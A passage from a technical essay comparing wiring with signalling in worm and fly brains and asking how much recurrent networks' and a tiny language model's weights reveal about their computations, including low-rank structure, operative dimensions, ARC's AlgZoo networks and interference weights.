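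The atlas also predicted the worm's undisturbed activity better than the anatomy did. Randi and colleagues recorded worms without the light-sensitive protein and measured how strongly each pair of neurons was correlated. Synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly. *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, a 2025 news article in The Transmitter, reports that earlier comparisons had already found no relationship between the two. Those comparisons were made after 2021, when a colour-coded map of cell types first let researchers identify neurons in whole-brain recordings. The simulation based on the connectome predicted the correlations somewhat better than synapse counts did, and the simulation based on the measured responses predicted them best. Its predictions improved markedly when only six neurons drove the activity. Those six were chosen for the best fit, which inflates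 the result, but the atlas also predicted the correlations better than the anatomy did when every neuron was driven.

Even when free to move, these engineered worms crawl at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so the atlas may be missing connections that matter only in an active animal. Stimulating one neuron at a time, like any single-unit test, also can't show what a group of neurons does together.

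### Different modules, different hubs

Wiring and signalling might still share a broad organisation even if individual connections differ. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) tested this on the 188 neurons in the worm's head. Synapses link about 9% of the ordered pairs of neurons, and the signalling network, drawn from the atlas, links about 3%.

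A clustering algorithm divided the wiring into 20 modules and the signalling into six. The two groupings scored 0.105 for similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Only the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, formed much the same module in both networks. Its neurons have just two synaptic connections to the rest of the head. The Simons Foundation (2022) reports that the pharynx also has less signalling outside synapses. Even so, signals pass between the pharynx and other modules much more than the wiring suggests.

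The hubs differed too. Both networks have a "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons that are also densely connected to each other. The signalling network's rich club had 16 neurons, and only two of them, AVEL and AVER, were also in the anatomical network's rich club. These two are a left-right pair involved in crawling backwards. Across all neurons, a neuron's number of connections in one network had a correlation of just 0.22 with its number in the other.

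Uneven sampling accounts for some of this. Neurons that Dvali and colleagues had data on more often tended to have more signalling connections (a correlation of 0.71). A connection may also be missing because the pair was tested too few times or not at all. But the hubs had more connections than sampling could explain, and the wiring still had more modules than the signalling network when both were cut to the same density.

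Anatomical hubs may matter more than this comparison suggests. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites recordings in which inhibiting several hubs disrupted correlations across the whole brain. The atlas records responses to activating one neuron at a time, so the two findings are compatible.

### The same wiring with fitted strengths

Wiring predicted signals far better in a second study from the Princeton group. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, by Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues, models brain activity as a linear network with random noise. The team allowed non-zero connections only where the worm has a synapse, and fitted their strengths to recordings from the atlas. They then tested the model on worms left out of the fitting.

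The model's predictions matched the measured responses 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. The repeated measurements agreed only modestly, because the same pair of neurons can respond differently from trial to trial and worm to worm, sometimes even with the opposite sign. The controls are more persuasive, since models with equally sparse but shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that the worm doesn't have did not improve the predictions. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

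Differences in method may explain why this seems to contradict the 2023 result, where fitted strengths still gave poor agreement. The earlier fit assumed a steady-state network and was part of a simulation with many other assumed constants, while the later model learned how activity changes over time. The worm's synapses appear to show where signals can go, but counting them doesn't show how strong the signals are.

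The good fit doesn't rule out wireless signals either. According to the preprint of the atlas, any head neuron can reach any other in at most four synaptic steps, so a fitted model could imitate a wireless signal by strengthening a wired route between the same two neurons. The mutants are better evidence on this point because their wireless signals were themselves altered. The Transmitter quotes Creamer as saying that wireless signalling may be very important for an individual connection.

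### Two models of the fly

The fruit fly has a much larger brain, and two models from 2024 use its wiring to predict its signals with very little tuning. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates more than 125,000 neurons joined by about 50 million synapses. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. The number of synapses from one neuron to another sets the strength of the connection, and the sending neuron's predicted chemical messenger determines whether it excites or inhibits. The only free parameter is the effect of a single synapse. With the published constants, a resting neuron fires only when spikes arrive through roughly 160 excitatory synapses at once.

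Shiu and colleagues tested the model on a motor neuron that raises the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. They activated 106 types of neuron with light in real flies and compared the results with the simulation. The model predicted that 11 types would raise the proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect also raised it. The model was right about 95% of the types. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 87%, but would have missed all 14 types that raised the proboscis.

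Across 164 predictions of several kinds, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% if one large test is excluded. With the real wiring, activating the sugar-sensing neurons drove the motor neuron in all 100 simulations. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100. The model did badly on inhibitory neurons because its neurons are silent at rest, which leaves no activity to inhibit. It also missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides.

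One of the model's correct predictions would be surprising if you looked only at individual connections. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that connect to aBN1 and cancel the group's direct effect, just as the two paths from A to C cancelled each other.

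In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues combined wiring data with training on a task. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share parameters, leaving only 734 to learn. They trained 50 copies to estimate motion in video clips, without using recordings from flies, and compared the ten best with 26 published studies. For all 32 cell types where the answer was known, the models typically predicted correctly whether the cell responds more strongly to light or dark. The models also identified the two families of neurons that detect the direction of motion.

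With the real connectome but random values for the 734 parameters, the model still predicted light and dark preferences well, but not responses to direction. A simple rule about wiring also could not identify the motion detectors. Detecting direction requires inputs from several points in the visual field, arranged unevenly. Nineteen cell types have such inputs, but the trained models predicted that only 12 of them would respond to direction.

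### How much does the wiring leave open?

Training on the task didn't always determine how the circuit works. T4c, a neuron that detects upward motion in real flies, preferred upward motion in some of the 50 copies, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. These versions had average task errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the upward and downward versions performed almost equally well. Two of T4c's inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped preferences for light and dark between those two versions. Recording T4c alone is enough to choose between the versions, and so to determine which input prefers light and which prefers dark.

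Knowing the wiring can reduce the number of recordings a model needs, because it rules out some connections. Suppose each neuron in the worm's head computed a weighted sum of its inputs. Without the connectome, each neuron would have 187 possible inputs, and finding their weights would take at least 187 independent patterns of activity, even with perfect recordings. The connectome cuts this minimum to about 17 on average. Noise and unrecorded neurons raise the number of patterns needed in both cases.

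Lappalainen and colleagues used artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits to test whether wiring predicts activity better when it is sparse. They took a trained network, copied only the pattern of its connections, and trained the copy on the same task. The median correlation between the activity of matching units in the two networks was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did. When the copy also received a noisy estimate of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. In a dense network, the pattern of connections alone is therefore a poor predictor of what each unit does, but adding even rough strengths makes the prediction much better.

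*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes stimulating neurons to estimate the effectome, a map of every neuron's causal effect on every other. The connectome serves as a prior, a starting estimate that data can override. In the simplest version of such an estimate, each effect is a weighted average of the value expected from the wiring and the value measured. If the prior counts for as much as five trials, the measurement has a sixth of the weight for a pair of neurons tested once and 92% for a pair tested 59 times.

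With enough data, the proposed method gives the right answer even when unrecorded neurons influence the recorded ones. Models fitted to activity don't have this guarantee. The same work suggests that the fly's signalling may be sparser than its wiring looks. In a linear model of the connectome, activity was best described by small groups of neurons, and stimulating one group had little effect outside it, even though short paths join almost any two neurons. This is a prediction from the wiring, and only experiments like those on the worm can test it.

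### One wiring diagram, many circuits

The oldest objection to inferring function from wiring is that chemicals called neuromodulators change how neurons respond or how strongly they affect each other. The standard example is the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach. Randi and colleagues describe the connections there as a menu of possible circuits, from which neuromodulators select a few. Learning can have a similar effect. In the fly's internal compass, experience determines which of the many anatomical synapses work.

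Raising the six-input voting unit's threshold by one gave it three more influential inputs without changing any weights. A neuromodulator that makes a neuron slightly less excitable could have the same effect, and a connectome would not show it. One animal's connectome might therefore correspond to several different circuits.

Neuromodulation probably accounts for some of the variation between trials in the worm, although Randi and colleagues didn't identify what caused the variation. Worm neurons have more potential neuropeptide connections than synaptic ones on average, according to The Transmitter. Most of these are inferred only from matching peptides and receptors. The 53 pairs in the atlas are much stronger evidence that worms use such signals.

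### Can activity reveal the wiring?

Inferring wiring from activity is difficult even when a simulation provides perfect recordings. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* simulated 512 neurons in 64 small clusters and used transfer entropy to infer which neurons were connected. The inference usually worked best on activity midway between network-wide bursting and noise-dominated firing. During bursts, direct and indirect influences look alike, and when noise dominates, a neuron's firing depends little on its inputs. The best conditions were less predictable in networks of nearly separate clusters.

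At the strictest cutoff and under the most favourable conditions, 53% of the inferred connections were real. Guessing would have been right 1 to 4% of the time, because only that share of possible connections existed. In networks of the same kind, the method found at most 43% of the real connections. With a looser cutoff, it found up to 77%, but at least three out of four inferred connections were then false.

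Predicting a neuron's activity is easier than finding its inputs. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) modelled each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of other neurons' activity, passed through a smooth threshold, and looked for the smallest set of inputs that accounted for the neuron's correlations with all the other neurons. In recordings of 128 worm neurons, the typical neuron needed only five inputs, which explained 62% of its variability. In recordings of 1,485 neurons from a mouse's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, the typical neuron needed 214 inputs, which explained over 90%.

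Many neurons may influence each cell even though a few are enough to predict its activity. If ten neurons always fire together, any one of them predicts an eleventh as well as all ten do, no matter which of them is connected to it. Lynn similarly warns that the weights may reflect wireless signals or unrecorded neurons. He also describes the mouse's neural code as highly redundant, and the more redundant the code, the less reliably a short list of predictors identifies causes.

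### What carries over to artificial networks?

In an artificial network, the weights and the fixed rules for combining them contain every route by which one unit can affect another. There are no neuropeptides, connections of unknown sign or missing neurons, and every intervention is exact. Predicting the signals from the full set of weights means running the network, so the prediction can't fail as it did in the worm. If a weight doesn't match one unit's influence on another, missing signals and measurement error can't be the reason.

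The worm's percentages don't carry over to artificial networks. Only 6% of the worm's tested pairs passed, partly because many real responses were too weak or variable to detect. In an artificial network, the experimenter can measure even tiny effects and has to decide which to ignore. Much of the success of the worm and fly models also came from knowing which connections don't exist. A dense weight matrix doesn't rule out connections, but it does give their exact strengths, which the worm's connectome lacks.

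The first of the three remaining causes of mismatch is dependence on state, which thresholds, saturation and attention all produce. Attention most resembles the crab's selection among possible circuits, because the text determines which tokens can influence which. But the signals that make this selection in attention are ordinary activations, so an experimenter can record and change them too.

The simulated fly brain also has redundancy. When Shiu and colleagues silenced single neurons in it, the effects were generally largest when the taste of sugar was weak. A stronger taste let the signal travel by more routes, so losing one neuron mattered less. Experimental error played no part, because they had complete knowledge of the simulated network and exact control over it. Someone who tested only strong tastes would have concluded that many of these neurons do little.

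The third cause is indirect paths. The 78 synapses onto aBN1 were correctly counted, but they couldn't reliably activate it because the same signal also inhibited it through three other neurons. When Shiu and colleagues silenced those three inhibitory neurons in the simulation, the 78 synapses were enough to activate aBN1. As of their 2024 paper, nobody had tried this in a fly.

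## Does a recurrent network's weight matrix show what it computes?

A recurrent network feeds its units' activations back through the same weight matrix at every step, so it can hold information after the input ends. Individual entries in this matrix usually reveal little about the computation, but combinations of them reveal much more. Finding the right combinations can require recordings of the network's activity, and some tiny networks have proved hard to explain by any method.

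### A memory hidden among random weights

Suppose that four units store one bit. Their activations r follow

τ dr/dt = −r + tanh(Wr)

where τ sets how fast activity fades, and each weight is a product of two numbers, Wᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ, with m = (1, 1, 1, −1) and n = (1, 1, 0, 0). Rows receive and columns send:

```
 1   1   0   0
 1   1   0   0
 1   1   0   0
−1  −1   0   0
```

A matrix built from one pair of lists like this has rank one, and adding a second pair usually gives rank two. In the rank-one network, every unit gets its input through a single number, κ = n·r = r₁ + r₂. Taking the dot product of n with both sides of the first equation gives κ an equation of its own:

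τ dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh(κ)

It has two stable states, at about 1.92 and −1.92, which represent the two values of the bit. Units 3 and 4 track the bit perfectly, each settling at 0.96 or −0.96 depending on the bit's value. But their columns in the weight matrix contain only zeros, so an experimenter can set their activity to any value without disturbing the memory. The list m determines what a unit's activity reflects, and the list n determines what the unit contributes to the network.

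Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, tried this on a larger scale. They trained a rank-two network of 100 neurons on a two-bit memory task, in which two input channels occasionally send a pulse of +1 or −1 and the network has to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each. They added 100 redundant neurons with zeros in both n lists, about 20 of them tuned to each bit. They then added a random number to each of the 40,000 weights, which filled the empty columns. The random numbers had about twice the standard deviation of the structured weights, so they made up roughly 80% of the variance in the matrix.

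A single 5-millisecond pulse to the original neurons switched the stored state, but 100-millisecond pulses to the redundant neurons did not, even though the two groups were now densely connected. A readout trained on the redundant neurons gave the wrong answer during the pulses and recovered soon afterwards.

The algebra guarantees this result only without the random weights. With them, a push on the redundant neurons reaches the others, but with random signs. Changing a stored bit requires pushes that match the pattern in n. If 100 neurons have equally large entries in n and each receives a push of size 1, matching pushes add up to 100, while pushes with random signs typically add up to about 10. The stored states are also stable, so the network recovers from small pushes.

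Dinc and colleagues showed this in one example network and note that stronger random weights would eventually overwhelm the computation. The redundant neurons were also artificial. In 50 networks trained on a three-bit version of the task, the researchers found few if any neurons that tracked the bits without contributing to the memory.

The random weights hide the memory from anyone inspecting single entries, but probably not from someone who analyses the whole matrix. Any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces, each with a strength called its singular value. With the published settings, the largest singular value of the random weights alone should be about 1.4. The two structured pieces should each have a singular value of about 3.5 if they are equally strong, so a reader could pick them out with a standard decomposition, without running the network.

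### Strong pieces that do little

The same decomposition works badly on networks that start from random weights and train without constraints. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (NeurIPS 2022), Krause, Cook and colleagues trained networks of 100 units on two tasks. In one, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must report whether the cued signal is positive or negative on average. In the other, it produces a sine wave at a requested frequency.

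Researchers rebuilt each trained matrix by adding its pieces one at a time, starting with the strongest. Two example networks needed 88 and 86 of their 100 pieces to roughly recover their original performance. Adding a piece sometimes made performance worse. When one network went from 60 pieces to 61, it began giving the same answer for positive and negative signals, because a slight change in its dynamics early in the trial sent the activity towards the wrong end state. The amount of variance a piece explained in the weights was therefore a poor guide to its importance.

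Yet fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in the networks' activity. Krause and colleagues therefore looked for directions that affect this activity. They sampled states along the paths the network normally takes and, at each one, found the direction a, of length 1, whose removal from the matrix

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

changes the next state most. Combining the results from all the sampled states gave what they call operative dimensions. Fifteen of these were enough for the signal task and 29 for the sine wave. A similar method applied to the rows of the matrix needed 27 and 41.

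These directions differ from the strongest pieces of the matrix because they depend on which patterns of activity occur. Removing a direction a changes the input that the units receive from each other by a(a·Wr), which has size |a·Wr|. The most important direction at any state is therefore that of Wr, and removing a direction at right angles to it has no effect there. Operative dimensions are the main directions of the input that units actually receive from each other. A strong piece of the matrix contributes nothing if it responds to a pattern of activity that never occurs, just as a large weight does little when its input is tiny.

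The method therefore needs states from the network's normal paths as well as the weights. When the states were chosen at random, the same number of dimensions performed much worse. The states also have to cover every condition of the task. A matrix rebuilt from the dimensions found when the cue selected one signal performed badly when the cue selected the other.

A matrix with few operative dimensions can still be dense. In a network of 100 units, each dimension can involve every unit, so a matrix rebuilt from 15 dimensions can have all 10,000 weights non-zero.

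### Why training leaves random weights behind

The weights after training are the sum of the random starting weights and the changes made by training:

W = W₀ + ΔW

*Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) studied networks deliberately built as the sum of a low-rank part and a random part. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues found in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020) that ordinary training produces much the same arrangement. They trained networks of 256 units on three neuroscience tasks, then replaced the weight change ΔW with low-rank approximations while keeping the initial weights W₀. A rank between 2 and 10 was enough to bring the loss below 5% of its initial value.

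They explained this with a linear network that has one constant input and one output. If b holds the input weights and c the output weights, the output settles at z = cᵀ(I − W)⁻¹b. Gradient descent towards a target ẑ then changes the recurrent weights in proportion to

(ẑ − z) u vᵀ, where u = (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹c and v = (I − W)⁻¹b

Here vⱼ is the settled activity of unit j, and uᵢ is how strongly the output responds to extra input to unit i. The change to the weight from unit j to unit i is the error times uᵢ times vⱼ, so every update is a rank-one matrix. Both u and v shift a little during training, but one rank-one component still dominates the total change. Training leaves the starting weights unchanged in almost every other direction.

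The learned part is also small compared with the starting weights. If ΔW has an overall size of 1, measured as the square root of its summed squared entries, and is spread evenly over a network of 256 units, each weight changes by about 0.004. The starting weights in one of Schuessler and colleagues' settings had a standard deviation of 0.056, about 14 times as much. The difference is greater in larger networks, because the overall size of W₀ rises with the square root of the number of units while that of ΔW stays about the same.

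This probably explains why decomposing the matrix failed in the unconstrained networks. Random starting weights like theirs have singular values of up to about 2, so the learned pieces may not be among those with the largest singular values.

The initial random weights, W₀, still matter after training. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ and kept the learned change, ΔW, performance dropped sharply unless W₀ was very weak. The factor (I − W)⁻¹ in the update depends on the particular random weights, so training fits ΔW to them. Krause and colleagues conclude that much of the trained matrix is functionally irrelevant. The two results are compatible because a matrix rebuilt from operative dimensions keeps the parts of W₀ that lie along those dimensions, while shuffling scrambles them.

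Weight decay gradually removes weights that training does not maintain. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η and decay strength λ, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, a weight whose gradient is otherwise zero falls to 37% of its starting value after 100,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after a million. A short training run can therefore leave nearly all the random initial weights in place, while a long one can remove most of those the task doesn't use. Krause and colleagues trained without weight decay.

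Shrinking the random weights also means that training has to change the weights more. In Schuessler and colleagues' linear model, the required change is roughly proportional to 1 − g², where g is the strength of the random weights. A network that starts with no random recurrent weights needs a learned change about 1.6 times as large as one that starts at g = 0.6 does. As decay weakens W₀, training should have to strengthen ΔW to compensate.

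Even without a random part, a weight matrix contains details that don't affect the output. Six vectors define a linear recurrent network of rank two, with one for the input, one for the output and four for the recurrent matrix. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) shows that only nine of the 21 dot products between these vectors determine what the network does. The other 12, which include each vector's dot product with itself, affect how it learns. Weight decay on the vectors penalises the sum of those six self-products, so it can change the weights without changing the network's function.

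### Adding up the paths

A signal in a recurrent network may pass through the recurrent matrix several times before it reaches the output. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca tested whether adding up these paths reveals what a network has learned. Their networks had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs. The inputs formed four modules of four. In the simplest task, the network had to report each module's average from five noisy readings.

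They put all the weights (input, recurrent and output) into one large matrix, divided it by its largest eigenvalue to get W*, and calculated

R = (αW*)² + (αW*)³ + … + (αW*)⁶

As in the series for the worm's wiring, each power of W* covers the paths with that many connections. Setting α to 0.8 makes longer paths count for less. Without the cutoff at six, the sum would essentially be the resolvent, (I − αW*)⁻¹. They then compared the ideal input-output map for each task with the input-to-output part of R and, separately, with the recurrent matrix. The table gives the average correlations over ten networks.

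| Task | Sum over paths | Recurrent matrix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.989 | 0.238 |
| Subtraction | 0.990 | 0.194 |
| Addition | 0.935 | 0.098 |
| Multiplication | 0.921 | 0.031 |

Sharma, Goodman and Akarca conclude that the weights alone don't recover the learned structure. But the low scores in the last column partly result from how they made the comparison. Inputs and outputs come in a fixed order, whereas hidden units can be listed in any order without changing what the network does. Suppose a recurrent matrix is perfectly organised for averaging, with four groups of four hidden units and equal weights within each group. If we list its units in random order, its correlation with the ideal map is 0.20 on average. A perfectly organised matrix would therefore score about the measured 0.238, but a disorganised one could too. A fairer test would first sort the hidden units by the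 module that drives them most.

The high scores for the path sum are also partly expected. In a linear network, the sum over paths, with no discount for longer ones, equals the effect of a steady input on the output. These networks performed almost optimally, so that effect had to resemble the ideal map. A correlation of 0.989 mostly shows that the averaging networks behaved almost linearly and that discounting the longer paths did little harm.

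In the multiplication task, the network has to output the first module's mean, then the product of the first two means, the product of the first three, and the product of all four. Because the means are zero on average, each product's average sensitivity to every input is also zero. The "ideal map" for this task therefore contains only the link from the first module to the first output. The path sum matches that map well, with a correlation of 0.921, but it does not show how the network computes the three products.

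Comparing paths of different lengths also shows which time steps the network uses. In another experiment, the networks received a real signal at every second step and noise at the others. A path of two connections carries the latest input to the output, and a path of four carries the input from two steps earlier. The module pattern appeared in the paths of two, four and six connections, which carry the real signals, and mostly disappeared in those of three and five. No single recurrent weight can show this timing, because all paths longer than two connections use the same recurrent matrix.

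All of these path sums are calculated from the weights, without recorded activity. They show that reading the entries one by one doesn't reveal what the network computes, but combining them can, at least when the network is close to linear.

A network can have small weights and still have strong paths from input to output. When the same researchers penalised the path sum instead of the absolute size of the recurrent weights, the trained networks had larger weights but weaker paths. The best of them also made smaller errors on test data.

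### A network with 432 parameters

Even very small networks can be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. ARC's researchers spent the most time on recurrent ReLU networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights. The estimate should be at least as good as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Its results for three networks were as follows.

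| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

The smallest network divides the plane of possible inputs into six regions and computes a linear function in each. ARC's researchers checked all six and derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this approach doesn't work for the 432-parameter network. Testing it on 1,000 random lists takes only about three million multiplications and gives an estimate of its error rate with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

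Five of the larger network's 16 hidden units are sparse, with few strong incoming connections, and ARC's researchers worked out roughly what they compute. Some of them hold the largest number so far, leaving out one position. This helps find the second largest number, because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. The researchers used the same idea to build a network by hand that reached 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's other 11 units have denser connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in the handmade one. The trained network used a small amount of weight decay during training, which evidently wasn't enough to make it sparse.

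Readers of ARC's post got further. One approximated four of the units with a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and the time since the largest arrived. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance in those units, but the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce it. Another reader found that almost every ablation badly reduced accuracy, so few, if any, units were redundant.

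A later analysis in the same discussion made the network linear by recording which ReLUs were active and holding that pattern fixed. Three directions accounted for 94 to 98% of the variance in the output scores when the largest number came before the second largest, and one direction accounted for 87 to 93% when it came after. The output was therefore low-dimensional even though the network used nearly all its units. However, each ordered pair of positions for the two largest numbers had its own linear map, and a list of ten has 90 such pairs. None of this work had yet produced an accuracy estimate that met ARC's standard.

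The network may be dense partly because it is small. ARC's handmade solution uses 22 hidden units, six more than the trained network has, so the trained network's units may have had to share work that a larger network could keep separate.

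## Which weights in a language model are only interference?

Storing features in shared dimensions connects them, whether or not the connections are useful. Weight decay can remove leftover random weights in a recurrent network, but it can't remove this interference as long as there are more features than dimensions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured what individual virtual weights do in a small trained model. They found helpful and harmful weights of every size. Deleting 70% of the connections hurt the model's performance very little, but about 100 million remained.

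### What counts as interference?

Olah and colleagues first studied the problem in a larger version of the three-feature copying network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active 2% of the time. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, 100 copy a feature to its own output and the other 9,900 are interference. They then trained a second network from a different random start. The copying weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

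Nobody knows in advance which connections in a language model are real, so researchers need a definition. Olah and colleagues considered two:

- Interference is the difference between a network's virtual weights and the ideal weights it would have if its features didn't have to share dimensions.
- Interference is any virtual weight whose removal lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

Under the first definition, a single weight can be partly real. If the ideal weight is 0.6 and the observed one is 0.9, the extra 0.3 is interference. The second definition, which Turner and colleagues use, classifies whole weights. A connection that exists only because of overlap but slightly lowers the loss is interference under the first definition but not under the second.

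In the copying network, every real weight should be about 1, so a size cutoff separates most of them from the rest. But in an earlier language model, the real and interfering weights of a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) overlapped in size. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues built a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Each output depends on a few inputs, with strengths anywhere between 0 and 1. About 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are real, and many of those are weak.

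Interference weights can outnumber real ones even among the large weights, because there are so many of them. Suppose the interference weights in this model follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25. Only 2.3% of them exceed 0.5, but that is about 370 weights, compared with about 100 real ones. Nearly four in five weights above 0.5 would be interference.

### Weighting connections by how often they are used

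The most direct test is to remove each virtual weight and measure the loss, but the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues already train dictionaries of ten million features, which have 100 trillion ordered pairs, and they worry that they will eventually need billions of features.

Cheaper measures multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of how its two ends behave on real data. Let xⱼ be the activation of the source, yᵢ the activation of the target and Uᵢⱼ the virtual weight between them. Expected residual attribution (ERA) counts the source's activation only when the target is active, while target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more weight to cases where the target is strongly active:

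ERA = Uᵢⱼ · E[xⱼ · 1(yᵢ > 0)]

TWERA = Uᵢⱼ · E[xⱼyᵢ] / E[yᵢ]

The term 1(yᵢ > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. A virtual weight of 3 between two features that are never active together scores zero on both measures. If a weight of 0.2 has a target that is active 10% of the time, and the source always has an activation of 2 when the target is active, its ERA is 0.04 and its TWERA is 0.4. It therefore ranks above the weight of 3 on both measures.

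Unused connections are common in larger models too. Turner and colleagues report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

These measures lose some of the appeal of reading weights directly. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that TWERA can differ greatly from the original weights and depends on the dataset. Measures that count only active targets also miss successful inhibition. If a strong negative weight always keeps its target off when its source is active, the two are never active together, and the weight scores zero despite its effect.

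Olah and colleagues tested weight size, ERA, TWERA and the frequency of joint activation against each weight's true effect on the loss in their 128-feature model. The measures looked much more promising when missing an important weight counted more than missing a trivial one.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rebuilt this toy model with one change, freezing the matrix that compresses the features. They then learned which weights to keep by giving every virtual weight a trainable score, instead of using a fixed formula. Each training step picks a random number k, mostly keeps the k weights with the highest scores, mostly suppresses the rest, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. This produces a single ranking that should work for any number of kept weights.

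The learned ranking found the real connections much better than any of the four simpler measures. Keeping only its top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all the weights, so removing interference improved the toy model. Arora and colleagues also note that testing one weight at a time does not measure how weights act together.

### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

Turner and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The researchers left out the normalisation steps found in most language models, so every path through the network is a fixed product of matrices.

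Each unit of the MLP layer responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced the units with a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to produce the same output from a larger set of more specific features, in this case 4,096. The transcoder's output doesn't exactly match the MLP layer's, so they added the remaining error back as a separate correction, which gives the expanded model exactly the same outputs as the original.

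They then multiplied out the matrices between every pair of endpoints. The model's 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions in the text.

| Virtual weights | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to next-token logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Features to next-token logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Inputs to next-token logits, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
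| Inputs to features, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Pairs of inputs to attention scores, in four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |

The total is 331,350,016, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. Training could not set these weights independently because the residual stream has only 256 dimensions. The 256 numbers that represent each token have to produce all 4,096 of its direct connections to the next-token logits.

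### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues ask how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions and whether that change makes them better. The first quantity is the weight's effectiveness:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and p is the model's output probabilities. The variance is computed under p, and E is the average over tokens of text. Variance is the right measure because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities. The formula approximates how far the output distribution would move if the weight were absent, measured in nats, the same unit as the loss.

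For a weight w that feeds only the logit of token j, the formula reduces to

½ w² E[s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 50% has an effectiveness of 0.125 nats. Adding the same amount to a token with a probability of 0.1% has an effectiveness of only 0.0005 nats, because that token remains unlikely either way.

The second quantity, helpfulness, is how much removing the weight raises the loss on average, so it is negative for harmful weights. Suppose again that a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token, bringing its probability to 50%. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 nats if that token comes next and lowers it by 0.38 nats if another does. The weight helps on average only if the token comes next more than 38% of the time. A weight that promotes a plausible token can therefore do harm by making the model too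 confident.

Because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, it takes a lot of text to tell whether a weight helps or hurts on average. The researchers estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights from 537 million tokens, but they measured helpfulness only for selected examples and random samples. They consider effectiveness similar to ERA and TWERA in practice. Its main advantages are that it follows each effect through to the output and, for weights that feed features, checks whether removing the weight would switch the feature on or off, so it can detect inhibition.

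### The connection from "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" still gets the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly high.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A positive weight towards a token that never comes next can only raise the loss, so this one is harmful. But it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths keep the probability of "utions" very low.

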